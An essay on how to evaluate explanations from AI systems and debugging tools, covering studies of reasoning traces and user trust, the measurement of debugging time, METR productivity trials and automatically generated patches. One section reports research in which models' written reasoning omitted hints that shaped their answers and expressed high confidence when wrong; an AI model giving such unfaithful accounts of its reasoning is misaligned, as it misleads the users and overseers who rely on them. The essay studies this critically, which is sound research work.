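Before answering, many recent models write out a long series of steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Some products show users the trace and others show a summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested both on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. The 25 participants in each group were high school graduates, who could follow the subject matter but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

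| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace, so Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly when they saw traces, the same as when they saw arguments for and against. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

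Participants also reported whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0 percent of cases and the traces helpful in 56.5 percent, even though the traces came from the model that gave the answers and a different model wrote the arguments afterwards. A team that relied on these ratings would have preferred the text that was less connected to how the answer was produced.

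In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into a model's reasoning about moral situations. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and description of one situation, along with the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

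| Planted flaw | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions, and their trust fell accordingly. They missed most omissions, which Park and colleagues found to be the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. Readers may also notice fewer errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks them whether the text contains one.

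Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement with the verdict and at −0.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues infer that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But noticing an error could also cause people to disagree with the verdict. The effect of tone is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned tone at random. Phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to report errors but barely changed their trust ratings, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

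### Whether the written steps drove the answer

A trace with no visible flaws can still be unfaithful, though many users assume otherwise. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its responses to be an at least partly faithful account of how it reached its answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence against this assumption. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both.

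Barez and colleagues note that other researchers have cautioned that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a trace may leave out the hint and still include steps that influenced the answer. Other tests put errors into the steps and check whether the answer changes. A change suggests that the model depended on the steps, but it may only have copied the final answer stated in them. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model followed an inserted wrong answer in 76 percent of trials on commonsense questions. How much the steps influence the answer may also depend on the difficulty of the task, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues.

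Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring but can't serve as an explanation of the model without further tests. They estimate that 21.7 percent of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 based methods or safety arguments on the assumption that it can. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers based on excerpts.

The confidence a language model expresses in writing can be a poor guide to whether its reasoning is correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the average confidence models expressed was 4.55 out of 5 when their reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was correct. A simple classifier that used the models' internal states distinguished wrong from correct reasoning with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for one that used surface features of the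 text.

Users are unlikely to detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it. Someone who knows the situation can notice a missing premise, but the text gives no sign that the model used a hint it didn't mention. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

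### Checking an answer

Some written explanations can be useful even if they are unfaithful. Suppose a model explains that a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres has a hypotenuse of 13, and therefore a perimeter of 30. A reader can confirm each step with a calculator. It doesn't matter whether the model worked this way or recalled the result from its training data, because her confidence comes from the arithmetic. If she instead accepts the answer because the steps look careful, she is relying on the model's process, so faithfulness matters.

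Whether an explanation persuades readers depends on qualities such as fluency, length and tone, which a wrong answer can share. Checking the answer can reveal that it is wrong, however well the model writes. By Bayes' theorem, an answer that passes a good check is less likely to be wrong than it was before the check.

Readers can check an explanation for contradictions without any outside information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it didn't.

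The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Although the contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to find the right answer, most participants accepted the error. Agreement was only slightly below the 73 percent for wrong answers shown without an explanation.

People can check an answer against outside sources only if they open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources in this study were real, relevant and generally accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when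 they gave weak support.

Making evidence easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in a model's answers about scholarly papers to the evidence for them. Participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. A team that defined success only as higher trust would have rejected the interface, although more caution may have been appropriate.

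Users can also benefit from a warning to check an answer when the model's confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues varied whether explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence, then analysed the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones there, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one, especially if they know little about the subject.

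Checking sources also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 2.11 minutes per question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. If faster completion were the measure of success, the extra time would count against the sources, even though participants who opened them were right more often.

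## What debugging time measures

Debugging time is the time a participant takes to find, understand or repair a fault, measured by a stated rule for when timing starts and stops. A tool can speed up one of these tasks without speeding up the others.

### Locating, understanding and repairing a fault

Suppose an online shop overcharges customers who use a £10 discount code. A programmer has located the fault when she can point to the line that calculates the price. She understands it when she can explain that the program adds tax before it subtracts the discount. She has repaired it when customers pay the right amount.

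Now suppose an explanation method highlights suspicious lines. With invented numbers, and with the clock always starting when she reads the customer's complaint, it might have these effects:

| Clock stops when she | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Names the faulty line | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Explains the cause | 14 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Submits a working repair | 25 minutes | 26 minutes |

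A team that timed only the first step would report that highlights cut debugging time by two-thirds, whereas timing the repair would show a slight slowdown.

If a tool proposes a repair, the programmer accepts or rejects it, and timing starts when the proposal appears. Accepting without reading is the quickest way to finish, so carelessness shortens this version of debugging time more easily than the others.

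Researchers also have to decide what counts as a repair. Ko and Myers faced this problem when they tested a debugging tool in 2009. To resolve one bug report, participants had to remove a checkbox, which they could do by hiding it, deleting the code that added it, or disabling all the code connected with it. The researchers settled for a written explanation of the failure and a proposed change, which judges scored against a rubric.

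### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose one participant spends 4 minutes reading an explanation and then 18 minutes finding the fault, while a participant without the explanation finds it in 20. The explanation saves 2 minutes if timing starts after the reading, but adds 2 minutes if timing includes the reading.

Whether to count training time is a similar question. In *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025), 18 people looked for planted faults in statistical models written with PyMC, a Python library. They worked first without the tool being tested, then with it. The tool displays charts and warnings while a model runs. The timed tasks excluded the introduction to the tool, which took about five minutes. Excluding it is reasonable for a tool that people will use for years, but less so for one they will use once.

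The rule for when to stop the clock can reverse a result. Suppose Hana submits a wrong diagnosis after 8 minutes and the right one after 25, while Ivan submits the right one after 20. Hana is faster if the clock stops at the first answer (8 minutes against 20), but Ivan is faster if it stops only at a correct answer (20 minutes against 25).

If a study stops the clock only when a participant gives a correct answer, someone has to tell participants when their diagnosis is wrong, and programmers at work often have nobody to do that. The rule also makes guessing worthwhile. If a tool lists ten suspicious lines, a participant can submit them one by one until the experimenter accepts one.

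When the clock stops at any answer, as it did in the PyMC study, participants decide when they have finished. People differ in how sure they want to be before they stop, and an explanation that makes them feel sure sooner will shorten their times even if it doesn't help them with the fault. Researchers don't have to choose between this rule and stopping the clock at the first correct answer if they record the time and correctness of every answer and let participants keep working after a wrong one.

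### People who run out of time

In most experiments with a time limit, some participants do not finish. Suppose ten people debug a program without a tool, ten others debug it with the tool, and everyone has 30 minutes.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean time of those who finished | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Mean time if the rest count as 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 22 minutes |

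The third row comes from (5 × 18 + 5 × 30)/10 = 24 without the tool and (8 × 20 + 2 × 30)/10 = 22 with it. The tool looks slower if the team compares only the people who finished, but faster if it also includes those who didn't, counted at the time limit.

The comparison of finishers is misleading because the tool helped more people to finish, including slower ones. Suppose the individual times were:

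- without the tool: 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 minutes
- with the tool: 10, 13, 16, 19, 22, 25, 27 and 28 minutes

Eight people finished with the tool, and the five fastest of them averaged 16 minutes, compared with 18 for the five who finished without it. The other three were slower, and because they finished, their times raised the tool group's average.

Counting unfinished attempts as 30 minutes is better but still understates the time people needed. If everyone who ran out of time would have needed 60 minutes, the means would be 39 minutes without the tool and 28 with it, a gap of 11 minutes instead of 2. *Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations* (2022) reports an experiment with this problem. About half the control group ran out of time on two of the tasks, and the researchers recorded their times only up to the limit. They note that the differences between the groups might have been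 sharper without the limit.

Statisticians call a time censored when they know only that it lies within some range, such as above 30 minutes. Researchers who time computer programs get censored times when they stop programs that run too long. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on choosing between programs that solve logic problems, recommends treating the cutoff as a lower bound on the true time. It compares this approach with the shortcuts of dropping the unfinished runs or recording them as finished at the cutoff.

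The usual remedy is survival analysis, which began with actuarial questions such as how long a person will live. In a debugging study, a fault "survives" until someone finds it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, presents three standard tools for this analysis.

A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of people who are still working after each minute. When everyone has the same limit and nobody leaves early, this is simply the share who have not finished. In the example, the shares who had finished were:

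| After | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 30% | 40% |
| 25 minutes | 40% | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 80% |

The calculation is more useful when people leave at different times. Suppose one of the ten people without the tool finishes after 10 minutes, another loses her internet connection after 12, and one of the remaining eight finishes after 14. The estimated share still working after 14 minutes is 9/10 × 7/8, or 79 percent. The person who lost her connection counts in the first fraction but not the second, because the researchers could observe her for only 12 minutes.

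A log-rank test checks whether two such curves differ by more than chance. If the tool made no difference, about 7 of the 13 people who finished in the example should have come from the group without it. Only 5 did, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time. Ten people per group are too few to establish that the tool helps.

A Cox model estimates how much more likely people with the tool are to finish at any given moment, among those still working. It can adjust for other differences, such as experience. It assumes that this ratio stays constant, which would be wrong for a tool that helps only in the first five minutes.

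*Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* used all three methods to analyse how long participants took to notice a first fault, and treated this separately from how many faults they solved. Across all tasks, the Cox model estimated that participants with the tool were 30 times as likely to notice a fault at any given moment as those without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 134, so the study supports the claim that participants noticed faults much faster with the tool, but not a precise estimate of how much faster.

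Survival analysis assumes that people who leave early would have progressed like those who stay, which is false if they leave because they are stuck. If a participant submits a wrong diagnosis after 8 minutes and goes home, counting her as finished treats the wrong answer as a success, while treating her time as censored assumes that she would have found the fault about as fast as the others. It is safer to report the share of all participants who have given a correct answer by each minute, counting her among those who have not.

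Researchers can also reduce the problem by choosing a generous time limit. *PLIERS* (2019), a paper on designing programming languages with user studies, describes limits long enough that participants who ran out of time probably would not have finished anyway, judging by the difficulties they were having at the end. Many reports make it hard to judge whether the limit mattered. *Controlled Experiments with Student Participants in Software Engineering* (2017) found that a third of the experiments it reviewed set no time limit, and 14 percent did not report how much time participants had.

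### Skewed times, practice and skill

Debugging times are usually skewed, because nobody can take less than zero minutes but a few people take very long. If five people need 10, 12, 15, 18 and 95 minutes, the median is 15 minutes but the mean is 30, although four of the five took 18 or less. Researchers often average the logarithms of the times and convert the result back, which gives about 20 minutes here and reduces the slowest person's influence. Comparing logarithms suits a claim such as "the tool makes a typical task 20 percent shorter". A company that pays for all 150 minutes should still care about the mean, because a tool that prevents an occasional 95-minute search may be worth more than one that saves everyone two minutes.

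Programmers also differ greatly in skill. Researchers can account for this by having each person work both with and without the tool, but people who have debugged one program are often faster on the next. In the PyMC study, the order of the programs was random, but the first task was always done without the tool. The effect of the tool therefore can't be separated from the effect of practice, and the egg-cooker experiment had the same problem with explanations and practice. Comparing the second and third tasks can show how much people improve when the tool stays the same, but not how much they would have improved between the first and second without it.

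Starting half the participants with the tool and half without it would balance the effects of practice, but this works less well if people remember what they learn from the tool. Someone who has learned from its warnings to check a particular setting will still check it when working without the tool, which makes the tool's benefit look smaller. Assigning each person to only one condition avoids this, but then differences in skill don't cancel out, and the study needs many more people.

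### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A participant can usually save time by checking less. Suppose a tool cuts the average debugging time from 30 to 20 minutes but raises the share of wrong diagnoses from 10 to 30 percent, and each wrong diagnosis costs another 90 minutes later. The expected cost of a fault is:

expected cost = debugging time + share of wrong diagnoses × cost of a wrong diagnosis

Without the tool: 30 + 0.10 × 90 = 39 minutes

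With the tool: 20 + 0.30 × 90 = 47 minutes

The tool makes debugging a third faster but the whole job about a fifth slower. Laboratory timing would show only the improvement, because the 90 minutes come after the study has ended. The tool saves 10 minutes but adds 0.2 wrong diagnoses per fault, so it saves time overall only if a wrong diagnosis takes less than 10/0.2 = 50 minutes to correct. That may be true of a student's exercise, where the next test run reveals the mistake, but it is unlikely for a billing program whose customers discover the mistake a month later.

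Instructions and incentives affect how people trade speed for accuracy. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers had an incentive to finish as quickly as possible. Such an incentive makes times easier to compare but may encourage people to skip checks they would make at work.

Without such an incentive, participants may use all the time they have. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) tested whether labels that name the algorithms in a program help people understand it. Nobody told the participants to hurry, and many stopped only when reminded that time was nearly up. The labels had no clear effect on completion times, perhaps because the time limits largely determined when people stopped.

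In the same experiment, participants with higher scores tended to be faster (Kendall's τ = −0.353 between time and score). Skilled programmers are faster and more accurate than unskilled ones, but any programmer can still trade accuracy for speed by hurrying. A correlation across people therefore can't show how a person's accuracy changes when a tool makes them faster.

### How speed, correctness and satisfaction correlate

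Usability researchers have long disagreed about whether a study needs to measure speed, correctness and satisfaction separately. Nielsen and Levy compared 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of them, users preferred the system they performed better with. Frøkjær and colleagues (2000) found no correlation between the three qualities in their own experiment and recommended measuring all of them.

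Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, tried to settle the question with raw data. They requested the data behind 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. In their figures, a positive correlation means that a better result on one measure goes with a better result on the other.

| Qualities | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and correctness | 54 | 0.247 |
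| Speed and satisfaction | 45 | 0.196 |
| Correctness and satisfaction | 39 | 0.164 |

All three correlations are reliably above zero, but none accounts for more than about 6 percent of the variance, so speed is a weak predictor of which participants were right.

The link between speed and correctness depends on what counts as an error. Mistakes made along the way, such as following a wrong menu path, correlated with time at 0.441. Errors in the final result, such as new bugs in edited code, correlated with time at only 0.155. Hornbæk and Law point out that in many of the simpler studies a task ended only when the participant got it right, so every mistake added to the time. The same happens in a debugging study that stops timing only at a correct diagnosis. If timing stops at any diagnosis, a wrong one is an error in the result, so the weaker correlation is the better guide.

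*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), however, reports evidence that objective and subjective measures share an underlying factor of general usability. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hornbæk and Law suggest that correlations are higher when researchers consistently use the same simple measures and ask about satisfaction after every task. The correlations in their own data are mostly positive, and in the studies with typical measures, people's preferred interface was about 20 percent faster. But even if the measures share a factor, a team can't infer the others from speed alone. Few of the 73 studies involved programming, and nearly half used simple tasks such as pointing and clicking, so the exact figures may not apply to debugging.

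### Felt time and clock time

Participants can also be wrong about how long the work took. Five of the studies that Hornbæk and Law analysed asked people how quickly they had been able to finish. The average correlation between their answers and the measured time was 0.30, but the results varied so much that this average was not distinguishable from zero.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 programmers working on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, including bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Most programmers used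 the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers believed that AI had reduced the time they needed by a fifth, when it had increased it by nearly a fifth. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they knew fairly well which tasks would take long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly because a programmer never does the same task both with and without it.

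The "measured" times depend partly on memory, because programmers reported how many minutes they had spent on each task. The team checked some of these reports against screen recordings. Reported minutes are still better evidence than an overall impression, since the programmers described one task at a time and the researchers compared the times. The times also included changes that reviewers requested, so a programmer could not save much time by submitting careless work.

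Researchers adjust for difficulty because chance can make one group's tasks harder. In this analysis, tasks with AI took 34 percent longer on average, but they were also slightly harder by chance, according to forecasts made before the random assignment. Adjusting for those forecasts in a regression on the logarithm of time reduced the difference to 19 percent.

Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. The programmers in their trial knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which makes it harder for AI to help. The programmers accepted less than 44 percent of the code the AI produced in Cursor. The more general lesson for studies of explanations is that felt time can differ from measured time. Rush told Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the study did not fully address why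 the two differed, and that time is only one aspect of productivity.

### How newer tools changed the measurement

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
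| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks that AI probably saved programmers more time by early 2026 than it had a year before, and that the new figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but take AI only 2. Others declined to take part at all, probably in part because the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks and people for which AI would have saved the most time.

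Newer tools also made it less clear what to time. Many programmers now use agents, AI systems that work on a task for long periods without supervision, and do something else in the meantime. Suppose a programmer spends 5 minutes describing a fault to an agent, which works for 40 minutes, and then 10 minutes checking its repair. The fault took 55 minutes to fix but 15 minutes of her time. If she would have needed 30 minutes to fix it by hand, using the agent delayed the repair by 25 minutes but halved the time she spent on it. For this reason, some of METR's programmers found it hard to report their time.

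Asking people about their productivity avoids these difficulties but measures felt time again. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data, treated these answers as very weak evidence.

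As one alternative, METR is considering giving programmers a fixed task to complete either with or without AI. Debugging experiments with planted faults already work this way. Participants can't exclude faults they would rather not look for by hand, and the researchers can check whether a fast answer was also correct.

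## Whether faster debugging means correct debugging

Researchers can check a participant's repair even when the bug is real rather than planted, by comparing it with the fix the program's developers made. Several experiments recorded both how long people took and whether they were right, and the most informative ones also included aids that were wrong.

### "Why" questions and ranked lists

In 2009, Ko and Myers tested a debugging tool called the Whyline. It lets a programmer click on something a program has displayed and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. It then shows her the statements responsible, which she can ask about in turn. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), call the test the most extensive evaluation of a debugging technique up to that time. Twenty people investigated two real bugs in ArgoUML, a diagram editor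 of about 150,000 lines. Those with the Whyline finished twice as fast as those with only a traditional debugger.

The Whyline finds its answers partly through dynamic slicing, which identifies the statements that could have affected a value during a particular run of the program. The tool therefore reports what happened in that run rather than estimating where the fault is. Its answer can't include a line that someone forgot to write, but it also shouldn't lead the programmer to code that had nothing to do with the output they asked about.

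Earlier slicing tools had done less well. Weiser and Lyle found no benefit when programmers used one on a 100-line program. They found a benefit after they changed the slicing technique, cut the program to 25 lines and replaced the tool with a printout. Kusumoto and colleagues found no significant difference on programs of around 400 lines, but they found a significant difference in the time people needed for some programs of 25 to 52 lines.

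Parnin and Orso tested a different kind of aid, a list of lines ranked by how suspicious they are. They used Tarantula, a technique that scores each line by how often failing and passing tests run it:

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

A line's score is F/(F + P), where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that do. If a line is run by both failing tests and by two of the eight passing tests, its score is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A line that every test runs scores 0.5. The score only measures an association with failure, so harmless code that always runs together with the faulty line gets the same score. A ranked list of lines also explains very little, because it doesn't tell the programmer what is wrong with a line.

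The 34 participants were graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. They had to find and fix a fault that made squares rotate abnormally in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines, and another in NanoXML, an XML-parsing library of about 4,400 lines. The more experienced participants found the fault faster with the ranked list in the easier task, but not in the harder one. Parnin and Orso had expected the tool to help more with harder tasks.

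Most participants searched the list for lines that fitted their own idea of the fault instead of working down it in order. Researchers who evaluate ranking techniques without users usually assume that programmers read from the top and recognise the faulty line when they reach it. But a line can look normal until the programmer knows what values it received, and finding that out takes time that a better ranking can't save.

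### Why two follow-ups disagreed

*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) summarises two later studies of the question that used more faults. Xie and colleagues found that ranked lists mostly slowed people down, while Xia and colleagues found that the lists made people faster and more successful.

| | Xie and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 207 undergraduates | 36 professional developers |
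| Faults | 17, in classic algorithms of up to 500 lines | 16 real faults from open-source projects |
| How participants began | With a brief look at the code | Mostly with the ranked list |
| Effect on time | Longer in most cases | Shorter |
| Effect on finding the fault | Helped only if the fault ranked near the top | Helped |

The accuracy of the list and the size of the program may explain much of the conflict. Checking a list takes time, which the programmer only recovers if the fault is near the top. Suppose she spends 3 minutes on the top few lines. The list then saves time on average if:

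share of lists with the fault near the top × search time saved > 3 minutes

In an invented example, a student who could search a short algorithm in 4 minutes benefits only if more than 75 percent of the lists are good, while a professional who would otherwise search a large project for 20 minutes benefits if more than 15 percent are. But large projects can also make lists less useful. De Souza and colleagues point out that a technique can place the fault in the top 1 percent of a 100,000-line program and still leave 1,000 lines to inspect.

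This reasoning doesn't fit Parnin and Orso's result, since their tool helped with the easier task. One reason may be that bugs can be hard to locate or hard to understand. A list can save a lot of time on a bug that is hard to locate, but very little when the programmer is looking at the right line and still doesn't understand the cause. Many programmers were unfamiliar with NanoXML's subject matter, whereas most people know how Tetris should behave.

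Experience may matter too, because the students had less practice at judging whether a suspicious line was at fault. The three studies can't separate these explanations, since they differed in participants, programs and faults. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers need to give people accurate and inaccurate aids for the same bugs.

### Good and bad patches

Automated repair tools propose a patch (a change to the code) instead of just pointing to suspicious lines. Many try changes until the failing tests pass. Since tests cover only some inputs, a patch can pass them all and still be wrong. For example, one machine-written patch stopped a loop from crashing by deleting everything inside it.

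In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues used machine-written patches to test how an unreliable aid affects debugging. They asked 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 crowd workers to repair up to five real bugs in Java programs. Each bug had two patches that passed all the tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked how acceptable the patches were, and the team labelled the higher-ranked patch high-quality and the other low-quality. For each bug, participants saw one of these patches or, in the control condition, only the name of the faulty method. A repair counted as correct only if it passed the tests and behaved the same as the original developers' fix.

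*Program Repair* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller experiment with 20 students and eight real Java bugs. Twelve students received reports from one of three repair tools. Depending on the bug, a report contained a correct patch, an incorrect patch or only a log of failed attempts. Four others received a list of suspicious locations, and four had no help.

| Aid | Correct repairs, Tao and colleagues | Average time | Correct repairs, Zhang and colleagues | Average time |
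|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 48% | 17.3 minutes | 70% | 21.8 minutes |
| Good patch | 71% | 14.7 minutes | about 90% | 19.8 minutes |
| Bad patch | 33% | 16.3 minutes | 23% | 17.0 minutes |

In both experiments, people given bad patches took slightly less time than people given only the bug's location, but fewer of their repairs were correct. In the smaller experiment, the group with bad patches was the fastest in the table. Researchers who measured only time could have concluded that bad patches help.

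Bad patches increased the time spent per correct repair in Tao and colleagues' experiment. Total time divided by the number of correct repairs was about 36 minutes with only the bug's location, 21 minutes with a good patch and 49 minutes with a bad one.

The differences in average time may be due to chance. Tao and colleagues found that the type of aid explained only 1 percent of the variance in debugging time, compared with 20 percent for the type of participant and 16 percent for the bug. Time was therefore a poor measure of the aid, even when the aid greatly affected correctness. After adjusting for other factors, good patches multiplied the odds of a correct repair by 3.5. The harm from bad patches was less certain (p = 0.09).

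Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap between good and bad patches, but some of it may come from differences in how hard the bugs were to fix. All three tools produced incorrect patches for a bug that only half the unaided students fixed, and correct patches for one that every unaided student fixed.

Participants weren't simply copying the patches. Both teams warned them that the patches might be wrong, and Tao and colleagues also asked them to justify their repairs and claimed to be holding back extra tests. When Zhang and colleagues asked students to judge the patches, the students recognised 21 of 23 correct ones but accepted most of the incorrect ones, recognising only 5 of 21. They spent longer on the incorrect patches, an average of 10.3 minutes against 7.3 for the correct ones.

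Good patches helped most with the bug that participants found hardest, a missing condition five lines above the line that crashed. With the good patch, 70 percent of repairs were correct, but nobody who had the bad patch or only the location repaired it correctly. On the easiest bug, participants who had only the location did best, perhaps because the fix was a common one they could work out themselves. A good patch gives programmers much of the understanding that they would have to find on their own with a ranked list.

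A correct patch may not help if it comes with several wrong ones. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) told two groups of developers which line of a C program was faulty. One group also received five patches for that line, one of which was correct. The researchers expected this group to produce more correct repairs, but it didn't.

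### Showing how a tool reached its patch

An explanation might help people tell good patches from bad ones. *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSD, a tool that records how it arrives at a patch. A language model proposes a cause for the bug and writes an experiment to test it, such as stopping the program at a certain line and printing a value. A debugger runs the experiment, and the model uses the result to accept or reject the proposed cause. After up to three rounds, the model writes the patch.

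The observations in these records come from actual runs of the program, whereas a language model's written reasoning can include invented evidence. In a further test, the researchers let the model make up the results instead of running the debugger, and the share of attempts that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73 to 63 percent.

The user study had 14 students and six professional developers. Each participant reviewed six patches, three of them with AutoSD's explanation, and judged each patch correct or incorrect or said they were uncertain. The study used 12 patches, half for real bugs and half for bugs that the researchers had created by altering short programs. All the patches made the failing test pass, but a third were wrong.

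In Kang and colleagues' study, participants took about as long with explanations as without them, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any patch. Reading the explanations takes time, so participants presumably saved about as much elsewhere. But they were more accurate with explanations on five of the six real bugs (the reported 83 percent), a benefit that a study measuring only time would have missed.

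The overall effect on accuracy was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker for individual patches because only about five people judged each patch in each condition. Accuracy improved on seven of the 12 patches and fell on two. The time comparison also leaves out the tool's running time. AutoSD took over nine minutes to produce ten patches, compared with about two minutes for the same language model without the debugging steps. The extra time matters if a developer has to wait for the result, but not if the tool runs overnight.

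Accuracy fell on two patches for different reasons. On one, participants accepted misleading reasoning without much scrutiny. The other patch was correct, but the explanation made participants more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. The researchers counted that answer as incorrect. In practice, it would have led to a further check, which is usually less serious than accepting a faulty patch.

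One explanation seems to have helped participants judge a patch, although only 16 percent of participants found it helpful. AutoSD confirmed none of its hypotheses about the bug, began to attribute the failure to the test instead, and then produced a wrong patch. Participants who saw the explanation judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't. A visible failure to find the cause is a good reason to doubt the repair. Selecting explanations by helpfulness ratings might have removed this one.

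More than half the students were satisfied with the explanations, but only one of the six professionals was. The professionals wanted shorter explanations and a clearer connection to what the program was supposed to do. Kang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two groups, so the professionals may have benefited from explanations they disliked.

### Aids that are always right

Some studies give participants no chance to notice that a tool is wrong. *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool that uses machine learning to highlight suspicious formulas. Each of the 120 participants worked on a spreadsheet with three faulty formulas. Some saw only a score for each highlighted cell, such as 80.92 percent suspicious, while others also saw one of several kinds of explanation. All participants then described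 in their own words why the formula might be wrong, and judges assessed their answers.

Well-designed written explanations improved participants' understanding of the faults and raised their trust in the tool. A strength of the study is that it judged participants' own descriptions of the faults, which can show whether someone understood a fault or only believed there was one. But the tool highlighted all three faulty cells and no others, so everyone who trusted it completely was right to do so.

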